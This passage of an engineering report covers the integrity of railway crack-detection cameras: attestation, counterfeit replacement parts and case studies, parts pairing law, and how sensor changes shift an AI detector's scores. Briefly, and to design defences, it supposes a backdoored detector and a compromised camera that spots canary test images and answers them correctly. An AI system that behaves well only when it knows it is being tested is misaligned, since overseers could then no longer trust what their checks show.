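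The railway can shorten the gap by restarting every camera at night, which also removes malware that exists only in memory. The protected part of the camera could also hash the weights again while they are in use. At an assumed 100 MB per second, hashing the 8 MB detector takes less than a tenth of a second. Most of a running program's memory is harder to check this way because its contents change constantly in normal use.

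Birkholz and colleagues also describe a protected timer that restarts a device unless it keeps receiving fresh, satisfactory results from the verifier. The timer would defeat malware that blocks restarts to avoid an update. It would also keep restarting healthy cameras on a line with poor radio coverage.

### Cameras that are rarely online

A camera on a remote branch line might connect only once a month. It can store its startup measurements and sign them with a nonce when it next has a connection, but then a fresh signature covers old measurements. The protected part of the camera can report how long ago it took them. The verifier accepts the evidence if

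(time since it sent the nonce) + (age of the measurements when signed) < limit.

With a 30-day limit, the verifier would reject eight-month-old measurements even if the reply took only two seconds. The camera needs a reliable count of the time since it started but doesn't need the date.

The camera may also have to prove its state to something other than the depot, such as an inspection train that collects its images by radio. In the RATS passport model, the camera obtains a signed result from the verifier while it has a connection and shows it to the train later. The result should have an expiry date, because an intruder who takes over the camera after it was issued can still present it.

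The railway has to decide what an unverified camera may do between connections. Oesch and colleagues warn that cutting off a healthy device can be as harmful as an attack. A camera that only raises alerts can probably keep working, with its alerts marked as unverified. The railway should still inspect that stretch of track by other means, because a lack of alerts from an unverified camera is weak evidence that the rail is sound.

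### Repairs and missing reference values

When a technician replaces a camera's main board, the new board has a different attestation key and perhaps a later revision of the boot code, so the verifier rejects the camera. Unless someone updates the verifier's records, it can't distinguish an authorized repair from tampering.

When the depot repairs a camera, it should calculate the expected hashes from the files it meant to install and register the new key as part of the repair. Accepting whatever the repaired camera reports as its new reference values would be easier, but it would also approve any malware that came with the board. If technicians repair 150 cameras a year and forget to update the hashes and key one time in ten, they will cause 15 false alarms a year. If a real intrusion happens once every five years, staff will see about 75 false alarms for each real one and may start to ignore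 the alarms.

A verifier needs fewer reference values if it reads the log of individual measurements instead of checking only the combined measurement. For a camera with four measured components and three approved versions of each, it needs 12 hashes rather than one for each of the 81 possible combinations.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a standard format for signed reference values. The November draft was in its working group's last call for comments. The format lets the chip maker, camera supplier and railway each provide values for the parts they know best. A manifest can have a validity period, and the verifier uses a separate list to determine which sets of values are active. A reference value can be a minimum security version instead of an exact hash, which avoids a new entry for every update. The format still needs adapting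 to particular hardware, as IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) does for Arm's confidential computing systems.

A CoRIM verifier accepts a manufacturer's claims about a device only if the device's evidence matches the manufacturer's reference values. A mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, since the manufacturer may not have published values for a new version.

When the supplier closes in 2041, the old reference values will still identify the old software correctly. The railway can archive them, calculate hashes from its saved firmware files, and set the verifier to keep using expired manifests. It can also store the cameras' own public keys in the verifier, which would avoid relying on the supplier's expired certificates. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe storing device keys this way as a means of trusting specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer vouches for.

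If the supplier never published reference values, the railway could measure several new cameras and use the results as a baseline. This would detect later changes but miss any problem that all the measured cameras already had. Even where reference values exist, a match in 2045 might show only that a camera is running software that the supplier considered safe in 2031.

### Correct measurements and wrong outputs

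A camera can pass every check and still miss cracks because its lens is dirty. It can also pass if the supplier released the detector with a backdoor in it.

Oesch and colleagues recommend occasionally sending devices canary inputs, which are tests with known correct answers. If a fault makes the detector miss a random extra 2% of cracks, testing it on 50 images of cracks it previously detected has about a 64% chance of exposing the fault. The same test would probably not reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger. A compromised camera might also recognize the test images and answer them correctly.

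The railway should vary the test images and keep them secret. It should also place some test objects in front of the lens, such as a metal plate with a known crack, because images sent directly to the detector don't test the lens or sensor.

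## Replacement parts: identity, custody and counterfeits

A test plate in front of the lens can show that a repaired camera works badly, but it can't show whether the new sensor is the one the railway ordered. Nobody can hash a sensor, so the railway has to identify it by its markings, any cryptographic key inside it, its physical quirks and the records that came with it.

### What identifies a part

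Some identifiers describe a whole design and others a single item:

| Identifier | What it identifies | How someone can copy it | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part number | A design | Print it on a different chip | The maker reuses it for a revised design |
| Lot number or date code | A production batch | Print it on a different chip | A distributor mixes batches |
| Serial number | One item | Read it from a genuine item and print or program it into others | The label wears off, or a technician doesn't record a swap |
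| Embedded key | One chip that holds a secret | Extract the secret, or steal it from the factory | The chip's memory fails |
| Physical fingerprint | One item, by its random flaws | Build something that gives the same responses | The item ages, or nobody recorded the original |

Many small parts have only a part number and a lot number. A serial number is more useful, but people can detect a copied one only by comparing records. If cameras 88 and 1,340 both report sensor serial number 55021, at least one record or sensor is wrong.

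### Buying a part that is out of production

If 2% of the cameras need a new image sensor each year, the railway will use 40 a year, or 440 over the 11 years after production stops in year 9. If it buys 300 beforehand, they will run out in year 17, and it will need another 140.

Some companies make discontinued chips under license, but perhaps not this one. The railway could take sensors from its own scrapped cameras, whose history it knows. Otherwise it has to try brokers, who buy surplus stock and sometimes chips that recyclers removed from old circuit boards. A dishonest recycler can sand off a chip's markings and print a newer date or a more expensive part number. Smith's *2024 Numbers Crunch* describes the same pressure during shortages, when buyers turn to unfamiliar sellers online.

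Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 parts reported in 2025 to ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic components. About 60% were obsolete, but 36% were still in production, so avoiding obsolete parts would not have kept a buyer safe. Programmable logic chips, including FPGAs, were the most frequently reported type, at more than 15%. The brands reported for the first time included Raspberry Pi and Phoenix Contact, whose products are common in industrial equipment.

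The total fell by 29% from the year before. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* gives that year's total as 1,055, but 248 of those came from a single US government report. Without them, the fall was about 7%. Chip sales rose by a quarter in 2025, and Akhoundov suggests that much of the growth was in advanced AI chips, which are hard to fake. These figures don't show how common counterfeits are, because reporting is voluntary. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of the reports, and chip makers 4%.

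### Inspecting and testing chips

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover this problem. AS5553 is for organizations that buy electronic parts. It tells them to prefer the original maker and its authorized distributors, keep records that trace each part to its source, and isolate suspect parts so that they don't return to the market. AS6171 describes laboratory tests and helps the buyer choose among them according to the risk. For the 140 sensors, a laboratory might:

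1. examine the markings and connections under a microscope for signs of sanding or earlier soldering
2. wipe the surface with solvents to see whether a false coating comes off
3. X-ray the chips and compare their internal wiring with a known genuine one
4. open a few and read the markings on the silicon, which destroys them
5. run the chips and compare their electrical behavior with the data sheet.

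Buyers who rely only on electrical testing may miss counterfeits, because a used chip with a new date printed on it may work perfectly for a year. Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits reported in 2025 had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed. The reports apparently gave no electrical result for the rest, so about two-thirds of those with a result had passed.

Suppose 7 of the 140 sensors (5%) are counterfeit, and two-thirds of counterfeits pass electrical testing. Testing would remove two or three and leave four or five, so the share of counterfeits among the sensors that passed would fall only to about 3.4%. The real pass rate is uncertain, because laboratories often leave successful results out of their reports and nobody counts the counterfeits that every test missed.

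### The counterfeit Cisco equipment

Counterfeiters also alter complete devices. From 2013 to 2022, Onur Aksoy of Miami sold tens of thousands of counterfeit and altered Cisco network devices as new, with an estimated retail value of over $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy*. He imported them from China and Hong Kong and sold them through at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts. ITPro's *CEO faces $15 million bill and prison time* quotes the department's description of the devices as typically "older, lower-model products", some previously sold or discarded. Counterfeiters in China had modified them to look like newer, more expensive models, with convincing labels, boxes and documents.

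Prosecutors said the counterfeiters often added pirated Cisco software, and sometimes extra components that bypassed Cisco's checks on the software license and the hardware. A device's built-in checks are therefore weak evidence that it is genuine if someone has had physical access to its internal parts. Many of the devices malfunctioned or failed. Some reached hospitals and schools, and the GSA Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud in US government purchasing, reported that others supported fighter jets and other military aircraft.

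Between 2014 and 2022, US customs officers seized about 180 shipments of counterfeit Cisco devices bound for Aksoy's companies. Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 telling him to stop, and he answered at least two by having his lawyer send forged documents. In July 2021, agents searched his warehouse and seized 1,156 counterfeit devices. He pleaded guilty in June 2023, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. He agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to Manufacturing Business Technology.

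Customs and Cisco had strong evidence long before the arrest, but a buyer on Amazon would have seen only an ordinary storefront. A buyer could have asked Cisco whether the seller was authorized and whether the serial number matched the model on the label. The serial number check would have caught a made-up number, though perhaps not one copied from a genuine device.

### Aircraft parts with forged certificates

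Aviation relies on documents more formally than most industries. An approved manufacturer or repairer issues an Authorised Release Certificate, which declares that a part is airworthy. *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026) describes this system and how one man got around it. An inspector checks the part and signs a certificate with a unique tracking number, and the issuer keeps a copy so anyone can verify it later. The certificate gives the part's serial number only where regulations require one, so certificates for bolts and washers do not identify individual items.

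Jose Zamora ran AOG Technics, a British broker that mainly sold parts for the CFM56, the engine on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. From January 2019, an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP sent him copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates, which Zamora altered and sent out with parts of unknown origin. In 2020, he began making his own certificates with help from a graphic designer. He also forged shipping documents to show that AOG had bought parts directly from Safran, which makes the engine in a joint venture with GE. AOG sent emails in the names of a quality director and other staff who apparently did not exist. By July 2023, Zamora had sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million.

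The fraud was discovered through a damper, a small part that reduces engine vibration. While discussing the correct configuration of these parts with the engine maker, TAP mentioned in June 2023 that it had some from AOG. Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson reported that the engine maker later told a court the damper "appeared to be older than represented". *The Great Airplane Engine Scam* (Berberi, 2026) adds that TAP's technicians had noticed wear on a supposedly new part. Safran found that the person named on the certificate had never worked there. The fictional quality director then asked TAP to return the parts for inspection, but TAP kept them in quarantine, which preserved the evidence.

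Zamora maintained that he had believed the parts were airworthy. Picken, the judge, found that without genuine documents nobody could confirm where the parts came from or whether they met the requirements. Some may have been sound, but airlines had to remove them anyway. The known losses came to £39.3 million, more than five times what the parts had cost. That total leaves out some affected companies, although the defense argued that it might count some losses twice. American Airlines had not dealt with AOG, but found AOG parts from other suppliers in 28 engines. It put its costs at $29.2 million, more than half of which went on leasing replacement engines.

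On February 23, 2026, Picken sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years. The court is handling compensation and confiscation separately.

People disagree about how much blame the buyers deserve. Addison Schonland, an aviation analyst whom Berberi quotes, argues that they skipped basic checks on an unknown supplier to save money. Picken thought they were entitled to assume the certificates were genuine, and described the forgeries as almost indistinguishable from the real thing. Both points seem fair, but the decisive check was to ask Safran, which did not require anyone to spot a forgery. Once TAP asked, Safran confirmed the problem in a few hours, according to Berberi. Any customer could have asked at any time in the previous four years. When the fraud became public, the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, told companies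 to ask the same question about every part from AOG.

The industry is moving towards digital certificates. GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) reports that 70% of surveyed companies had taken steps towards using them, and that GE would use a tool to check that each signatory exists and has the authority to sign. A digital signature would have exposed Zamora's edits to genuine certificates. But a dishonest broker could still reuse a genuine certificate for 100 washers by sending it with several batches of 100. To prevent this, the issuer would have to track how many parts each certificate covers and who has bought them.

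The railway's sensors have no equivalent of the release certificate unless the railway's contract requires one. The railway could ask for a record of every handover since the sensors left the factory, with dates, quantities and seal numbers, and confirm a sample of the entries directly with the companies named. It should look up the companies' contact details itself, because a forged record may list the forger's phone number.

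### Identifying a chip by its flaws

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns small manufacturing differences between chips into an identifier. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way nearly every time because of tiny differences between the transistors in each cell.

The factory reads 256 such cells and stores the result. A verifier later reads them again and counts how many have changed. Suppose a genuine chip typically differs from its record in 10% of the cells (about 26), while a different chip differs in half (about 128). If the verifier accepts up to 64 differences, a random other chip has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing. Aging makes the cells less consistent. If the typical difference rose to 20% after 15 years, the verifier would reject a genuine chip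 about 2% of the time.

Chips can also derive a secret key from their cells, using stored correction data to remove the noise, so a thief finds no key in the chip when the power is off. "Unclonable" is too strong a word, however, because researchers have trained software to predict the responses of some PUF designs and have used specialized laboratory equipment to copy a memory PUF's startup pattern onto another chip. A PUF also helps only if someone trustworthy measured the chip before it changed hands, so it can't help verify a 12-year-old chip from a broker if nobody ever recorded those measurements.

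An image sensor without a PUF still has a usable fingerprint, because some of its pixels are dead and others are slightly more or less sensitive than their neighbors. The calibration file for camera 412 already records many of these flaws. If a picture of a blank surface has dead pixels in completely different places, someone has probably replaced the sensor or installed the wrong calibration file. New dead pixels appear with age, so the railway should compare the overall pattern. A forger who controls the connection to the processor could add the old sensor's pattern to the new one's pictures, but a careless repairer or dishonest broker is unlikely to try.

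### From the factory record to a recorded repair

Computer makers can give a buyer a signed list of the parts in each machine. The Trusted Computing Group's format for this is the platform certificate, which ties the list to the device's root of trust, such as its TPM. The group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) allows an entry to include a component's maker, model and serial number, so the certificate can serve as an HBOM for an individual machine.

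Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built a working prototype around these certificates for NIST, in the guide known as SP 1800-34. They used laptops and servers from several manufacturers. If the railway's supplier adopted the same approach, the process for a camera would be:

1. *Factory record*: After assembly, the supplier lists the camera's components, links the list to the key in its security chip, and signs it.
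2. *Collection*: When the camera arrives, the depot connects it to an isolated network and obtains the certificate from the camera or the supplier's website.
3. *Source check*: The depot verifies the supplier's signature and challenges the camera to prove that it holds the key named in the certificate.
4. *Comparison*: A program reads the camera's actual components and compares them with the list.
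5. *Registration*: If they match, the depot adds the camera and its components to its inventory.
6. *Recorded change*: After a repair, the depot signs a delta certificate, which lists what changed and refers back to the factory's certificate.

In readable form, the delta certificate for a new sensor might contain:

```json
{
  "device": "railcam-0412",
  "changes_to": "factory certificate, 2027-01-18",
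  "issuer": "railway depot",
  "date": "2038-05-14",
  "removed": {"type": "image sensor", "model": "IS-200", "serial": "31877"},
  "added":   {"type": "image sensor", "model": "IS-200", "serial": "55021"}
}
```

Without this record, every later check would report a mismatch. Over 20 years, the delta certificates form a chain that shows each authorized change. The manufacturers in the project handled repairs differently. For Dell's servers, a Dell technician created a new list and the company signed it. This process would stop working if Dell closed. A delta certificate signed by the owner avoids this problem.

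The project tested the comparison by giving one machine another machine's record, and by changing the virtual hardware of a simulated computer. The system detected both, which shows that it can find differences between two lists. But Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a red-team exercise, in which testers try to deceive the system as attackers would, and they leave out anything the customer can't verify electronically.

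The comparison is only as good as the information each component provides. The Seagate hard drives in the project had their own keys, so they could sign a fresh challenge and report the hashes of their firmware. Any component that supports SPDM can do the same. A simpler component may provide only a serial number, which a counterfeit can copy. The list also can't reveal a component that doesn't identify itself, such as the undocumented radios discussed in a later section.

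A genuine part that someone altered in transit, like the tampered return that Huang describes, is difficult for all these methods. So is a part with no digital identity, such as a simple sensor or a power supply.

| Method | Genuine part altered in transit | Part with no digital identity |
|---|---|---|
| Custody documents | Reveal it only if a seal or handover record shows a problem | Cover it, if the documents are genuine |
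| Laboratory tests | May find physical changes but can easily miss altered firmware | Work well, though some destroy the part |
| PUF | Confirms the chip but not its firmware or what is connected to it | Doesn't apply, unless the part has measurable flaws |
| Platform certificate | Reveals a swapped component, and altered firmware only if the part measures it reliably | Lists only what a person enters |

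The railway can use different combinations of methods for different parts. A processor board should have a key and a platform certificate. For the broker's sensors, laboratory tests on a sample and a dead-pixel record for each sensor would be more useful.

### Parts pairing

A device can also enforce its list of parts. In parts pairing, the manufacturer links a component to one device, usually by serial number or key, and the device rejects or limits a replacement until the manufacturer approves it.

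Pairing parts to a device has a reasonable security case. A fake fingerprint reader could unlock a phone for a thief, and a malicious sensor could send the camera old pictures of sound rails. Pairing also makes stolen devices less valuable as a source of parts, and it can stop a counterfeit battery from causing a fire. If nobody inspects a device after a repair, an automatic check may be the only check it gets.

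The objection to requiring the manufacturer's approval for replacement parts is that the manufacturer then decides what the owner may install. It can charge for approval, refuse independent repairers, or reject a genuine sensor from the owner's own scrapped camera. If the supplier closes in 2041 and its approval server shuts down, the railway could be left with genuine spares that won't work in its cameras. Railways have already had a dispute over software locks. In 2023, researchers hired by a Polish repair workshop reported finding code in Newag trains that stopped them from running after they had been in independent workshops. Newag denies responsibility for the code.

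Pairing shows only that the manufacturer accepts a part, not whether the part works, although its defenders sometimes suggest it proves more. Most of the security benefit comes from detecting that a part has been replaced. Whether the device should then stop working depends on what the device does and who can override the decision.

When a computer's components no longer match its record, the NIST prototype shows the mismatch on a dashboard and staff decide what to do. One of the HP laptops was stricter and locked itself when someone removed its cover, but the owner's administrator could unlock it. For the camera, reporting an unregistered sensor seems better than refusing it. The camera could treat the sensor like a missed attestation and mark its alerts until the depot checks the repair and signs a delta certificate. A door lock or brake controller might justify refusing an unregistered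 part, provided the owner can approve it without the manufacturer.

Laws have started to limit pairing, mainly for consumer products. Oregon's Senate Bill 1596, passed in 2024, forbids manufacturers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance, or show misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. The ban covers consumer electronics first made and sold after January 1, 2025, but exempts motor vehicles, medical devices and game consoles. The state can impose fines starting in July 2027. An accurate notice that a part is unregistered would probably still be legal.

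An EU repair directive that has applied since July 31, 2026 forbids manufacturers from obstructing repair through hardware, software or contract terms unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons. It protects the use of second-hand and compatible parts that meet legal requirements. The directive covers consumer goods for which other EU laws already set repair rules, such as phones and washing machines. A separate EU regulation on phones and tablets permits paired parts but requires manufacturers to give professional repairers the software they need to make those parts work. The section on revalidation covers how the law treats a replacement that differs from the original.

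These rules probably don't cover trackside cameras, so the railway would have to negotiate its own terms. The contract could require the supplier to list every paired component and provide an approval tool that works without the supplier's servers. During acceptance, the depot should test the tool by disconnecting it from the internet and swapping the sensors of two cameras.

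## How a replaced part changes the output of an unchanged model

Even a genuine sensor with a complete custody record can make a camera worse at finding cracks, although nobody has changed the detector. The detector computes a function f of the picture x that it receives, and x depends on the scene in front of the lens:

x = g(scene) = P(S(scene))

The sensor S turns light into numbers, and the image processing P turns those numbers into a finished picture, x. The supplier trained the model f on pictures from the original sensor and processing. If a technician fits a different sensor, x changes, so f may give a different score for the same crack even though every file still matches its hash. Engineers call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift.

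### A new sensor in an old camera

Suppose the substitute sensor that the railway starts fitting in year 10 differs from the original in its noise and its tone curve, the rule that converts brightness into pixel values. With invented numbers, a hairline crack might appear as follows:

| | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value of the crack | 60 | 45 |
| Pixel value of the steel around it | 80 | 57 |
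| Difference | 20 | 12 |
| Typical noise | 4 | 6 |
| Difference divided by noise | 5 | 2 |

In the second picture, the contrast between the crack and the steel is only twice the noise, down from five times in the first. A technician comparing the two might notice only that the second is a little darker.

The detector gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the camera raises an alert at 0.50 or above. Suppose cracks score 0.74 on average with the old sensor and 0.66 with the new one, while sound rail averages 0.20 with both. If the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.14 for cracks and 0.10 for sound rail, the results (also invented) are:

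| | Old sensor, threshold 0.50 | New sensor, threshold 0.50 | New sensor, threshold 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks found per 1,000 | 957 | 873 | 957 |
| False alarms per 1,000 pictures of sound rail | 1 | 1 | 14 |

With the threshold left at 0.50, the cameras miss 127 cracks in 1,000 instead of 43 and no longer meet the railway's requirement to detect 95 in 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 restores the old detection rate but produces about ten times as many false alarms. If the scores for sound rail had also fallen by 0.08, the lower threshold would have restored the detection rate without adding false alarms. The railway therefore needs to know whether the new sensor has shifted all the scores by the same amount or has made cracks harder to tell from sound rail.

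### Separating the sensor, the processing and the chip

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues used five phones to photograph pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a screen in a darkened room. They ran one unchanged image classifier on all the photos. Accuracy was similar for every phone, at 59% to 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right with at least one phone's photo and wrong with another's.

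The team then tried to isolate the causes. They converted the same raw photos with two different programs, to imitate two phones' image processing, and the model's answer switched between right and wrong for 14.1% of the photos. Saving the same raw photos in four file formats caused such switches for 9.7%. To test the processor and operating system, the team gave five phones identical stored files. Only 0.64% of the answers switched, apparently because some phones decoded JPEG files differently, and none switched with a lossless format.

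These percentages cannot be added together, partly because five phones have more chances to produce different results than two conversion programs do. Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing and compression explain most of the instability, but when they converted raw images from two phones in the same way, instability fell by only 11.5%. The phones may have already processed their "raw" files, or the sensors and lenses may account for much of the remaining instability, but no experiment isolated the sensor.

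A camera's image processing can also hide a change in lighting. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a test of four control models on a robot arm with two ordinary USB cameras. The room light fell to about one eleventh of its initial level, but the recorded images were barely darker. A replacement camera with different automatic exposure might pass on much more of the change. The railway should therefore keep the pictures from an acceptance test, because a note of the light level would not show what the detector received.

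A replacement board may carry a different accelerator, which can change the results by rounding differently, as can happen when a compiler merges steps. The order of additions can also change the result. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic of an uncompressed model, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the runtime chooses its routines to suit the processor, so the same model can add numbers in a different order on each chip. Integer addition is exact in any order, which removes this problem on the Arm processors the paper covers. The camera's 8-bit detector should benefit too, although another accelerator might round differently when it rescales results between layers.

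As with compiled copies, these tiny differences matter only when two answers are almost tied. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images. Near-ties do occur in practice. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, can rank a different structure first on a different type of chip, even with the same weights, input and random seed.

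The software setup that comes with a new accelerator probably poses a greater risk than the way the accelerator rounds numbers. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) tested 12 combinations of accelerator and task. When the researchers followed the chip makers' advice for converting the model but left the surrounding processing unchanged, accuracy improved in 10 combinations. When they followed the advice for the whole system, every combination ran faster, but accuracy fell in eight.

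### Breast-screening machines and fixed thresholds

Breast screening provides the best real-world evidence, because screening services record both the X-ray machine used and the eventual diagnosis. In the Grampian region of Scotland, a commercial AI called Mia scored X-ray images from 55,916 past screening examinations. At the threshold its supplier had set in advance, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had called back.

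A threshold adjusted to the local machines lowered Mia's call-back rate, but the rate then jumped on a different date for each of four machines, when that machine's software was upgraded. The monthly rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had updated Mia, and the human readers' performance did not get worse. Because the jumps happened on different dates, a change in the women screened or the season is an unlikely explanation. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia would have called back 13.0% of the women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

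*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in those images as hardly visible to the human eye. People are also a poor check because they may be sensitive to different things than a model is. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists and AI on 28,278 examinations. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with more false alarms from a combined AI model but not from radiologists, while stronger breast compression was associated with more false alarms from radiologists but not from the AI.

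Replacing the whole machine can have a similar effect to a software upgrade. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's AI would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The team also ran the AI at 12 sites without letting its results affect anyone's care. After two weeks, its call-back rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, about two to three times those of the first human readers. The team reset the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

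The machines were only part of the cause, since the original thresholds came from data about eight years old and the readers and patients had also changed. But the AI still ranked cases as well as before, with a 98% chance of scoring a breast with cancer higher than a healthy one in both the old and the new data. This resembles the harmless version of the camera example, in which all the scores move together.

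Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found differences between machines that a new threshold could not fully correct. They ran another commercial AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. With a single threshold of 23, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found on Philips images, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

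The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens machines, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. With these thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer examinations, but it still missed 8 of the 33 cancers in the Philips examinations. The company had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the poor result on Philips. The number of cancers is small, and Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, so performance on new patients could be worse.

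### Moving a camera or lidar to another vehicle

On vehicles and robots, a sensor's position matters as well as its type. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues simulated the same six cameras on an SUV and on a small car, where they were closer together and 50 cm lower. Detectors trained on one layout were significantly less accurate on the other. Designs such as BEVFormer, which uses the cameras' positions to combine their views into a map of the surroundings, lost the least accuracy. A bent bracket on a trackside pole could have a similar effect even if every part of the camera is original.

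An overall score can hide a large loss on one type of object. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) took a detector trained on data from a robotaxi's lidars, which measure distance with laser light, and ran it on data from a self-driving bus with different types of lidar in different positions. It scored 53.1 out of 100 overall, while a detector trained on the bus scored 62.0. Compared with a detector trained on both vehicles, it did as well on pedestrians and three points worse on cars, but it scored 36.4 instead of 86.6 on buses. A railway that tested a new sensor mainly on wide cracks might similarly miss a large loss on narrow ones.

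### Correcting the picture, the threshold or the model

The least intrusive remedy is to recalibrate the sensor so that its pictures resemble the old ones. In the invented example, the camera could convert each pixel value v to 60 + (v − 45) × 5/3, which returns the crack to 60 and the steel to 80. But the conversion also raises the noise from 6 to 10, so the difference between crack and steel is still only twice the noise. Recalibration can correct a changed tone curve, but it can't recover detail that the sensor never captured. Because the rail does not move, the camera could also average six or seven pictures taken between trains, which would bring the noise back to about 4.

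Sensors also drift with age, so one calibration may not last. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) describes a model that corrects for gas sensors' lost sensitivity on the device, after a few exposures to known gases. The device doesn't have to send its data away for retraining, but each device then has its own version of the model, which a verifier can't compare with a single approved hash.

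Adjusting the alert threshold leaves the detector's weights unchanged. The safest way to choose a threshold is to use pictures from the new sensor in which someone has marked the cracks. Without them, the railway might set the threshold so that the new cameras raise as many alerts as the old ones. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested this method on models that recognize dividing cells in tissue images from an unfamiliar scanner. For one model, matching the old alert rate raised F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms where 1 is perfect, from 0.725 to 0.760. But when the researchers changed the mix so that only 20% of the cells were dividing, the same adjustment reduced F1 from 0.609 to 0.566.

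The method assumes that whatever the model detects is as common as before. Suppose the old cameras flag 2% of rail sections and the railway sets the new ones to flag 2% as well. If the new cameras cover a worn line where 4% of sections have cracks, they can find at most half of the cracked sections.

Retraining can deal with larger changes if somebody labels enough data. Tanaka and colleagues raised the taxi detector's score on the bus from 53.1 to 61.8 by fine-tuning it on a tenth of the bus data. Using labels generated by another model instead lowered the score from 53.1 to 52.0. Training on data from both vehicles from the start gave 64.5 on the bus and raised the taxi score from 58.6 to 63.3, so one detector might work for cameras with either sensor.

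Cidon and colleagues trained their classifier to give similar results for a photo and an altered version of it. Instability across photos from two phones was 7.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.9% when the altered versions were matching photos from the second phone. It was 4.2% with only ten photos of each type of object from the second phone, and 4.5% with random changes of color, contrast and compression, which required no new photos. The researchers claim a 75% reduction in the paper's summary, but instability in their best result was 46% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

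There is similar evidence for other sensors. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that all five models it tested were sensitive to the choice of scanner, and that training them to ignore it reduced the variation without reducing accuracy. *LightLoc++* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar lidars after training on several lidars that had recorded the same places at the same time. But retraining produces a new detector, which the railway's supplier has to sign and convert for each chip, and a supplier that has closed can't do this.

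The railway can find out which of these remedies it needs by running the old and new parts side by side. The depot could mount an old and a new camera on one pole, run the same detector on both and compare the scores picture by picture. Changes in the rail or the weather would affect both cameras equally. Most pictures will show sound rail, so the railway also needs test plates with known cracks. It should start the comparison while it still has working cameras with the original sensor.

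If there are too many combinations to test in full, the model's internal calculations may indicate which are riskiest. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measured how much changing the robot, camera or lighting altered four control models' internal representations of their wrist-camera images. Larger changes in these representations tended to accompany larger drops in success, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.76. Correlations of this size can guide which combinations to test first, but they are too weak to justify approving a sensor.

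### Whether a better specification would be enough

An engineer might object that these problems come from poor purchasing, and that any sensor should work if it meets specified limits on noise, tone curve and resolution. This view has some support, because many substitutions do little harm. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports that AI models gave most tissue slides the same cancer grade whichever of three scanners was used. In *UniISP* (2026), image-processing software trained only on Sony camera data also worked on Nikon images, with a detection score 2.1 points below the comparison system.

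A good specification would exclude some bad sensors, but it is hard to know which properties to limit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested an AI that looks for nodules in lung scans. Cutting the X-ray dose to a quarter, which makes the images noisier, reduced the number of nodules it found from 57 to 52 out of 126. The thickness of the image slices had a much larger effect, so a buyer who had limited the noise would have controlled the less important property.

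A part number also doesn't specify much of what affects the image. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK. Machines of each of the seven models ran between two and seven different software versions, and one model had ten different image-processing versions or settings. Radiation doses on the Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. Manufacturers' release notes were not always complete, hospital physics departments did little routine testing of image processing, and operators sometimes could not reverse an update that had caused problems. The AI that did badly on Philips images in Switzerland was licensed for all three types of machine.

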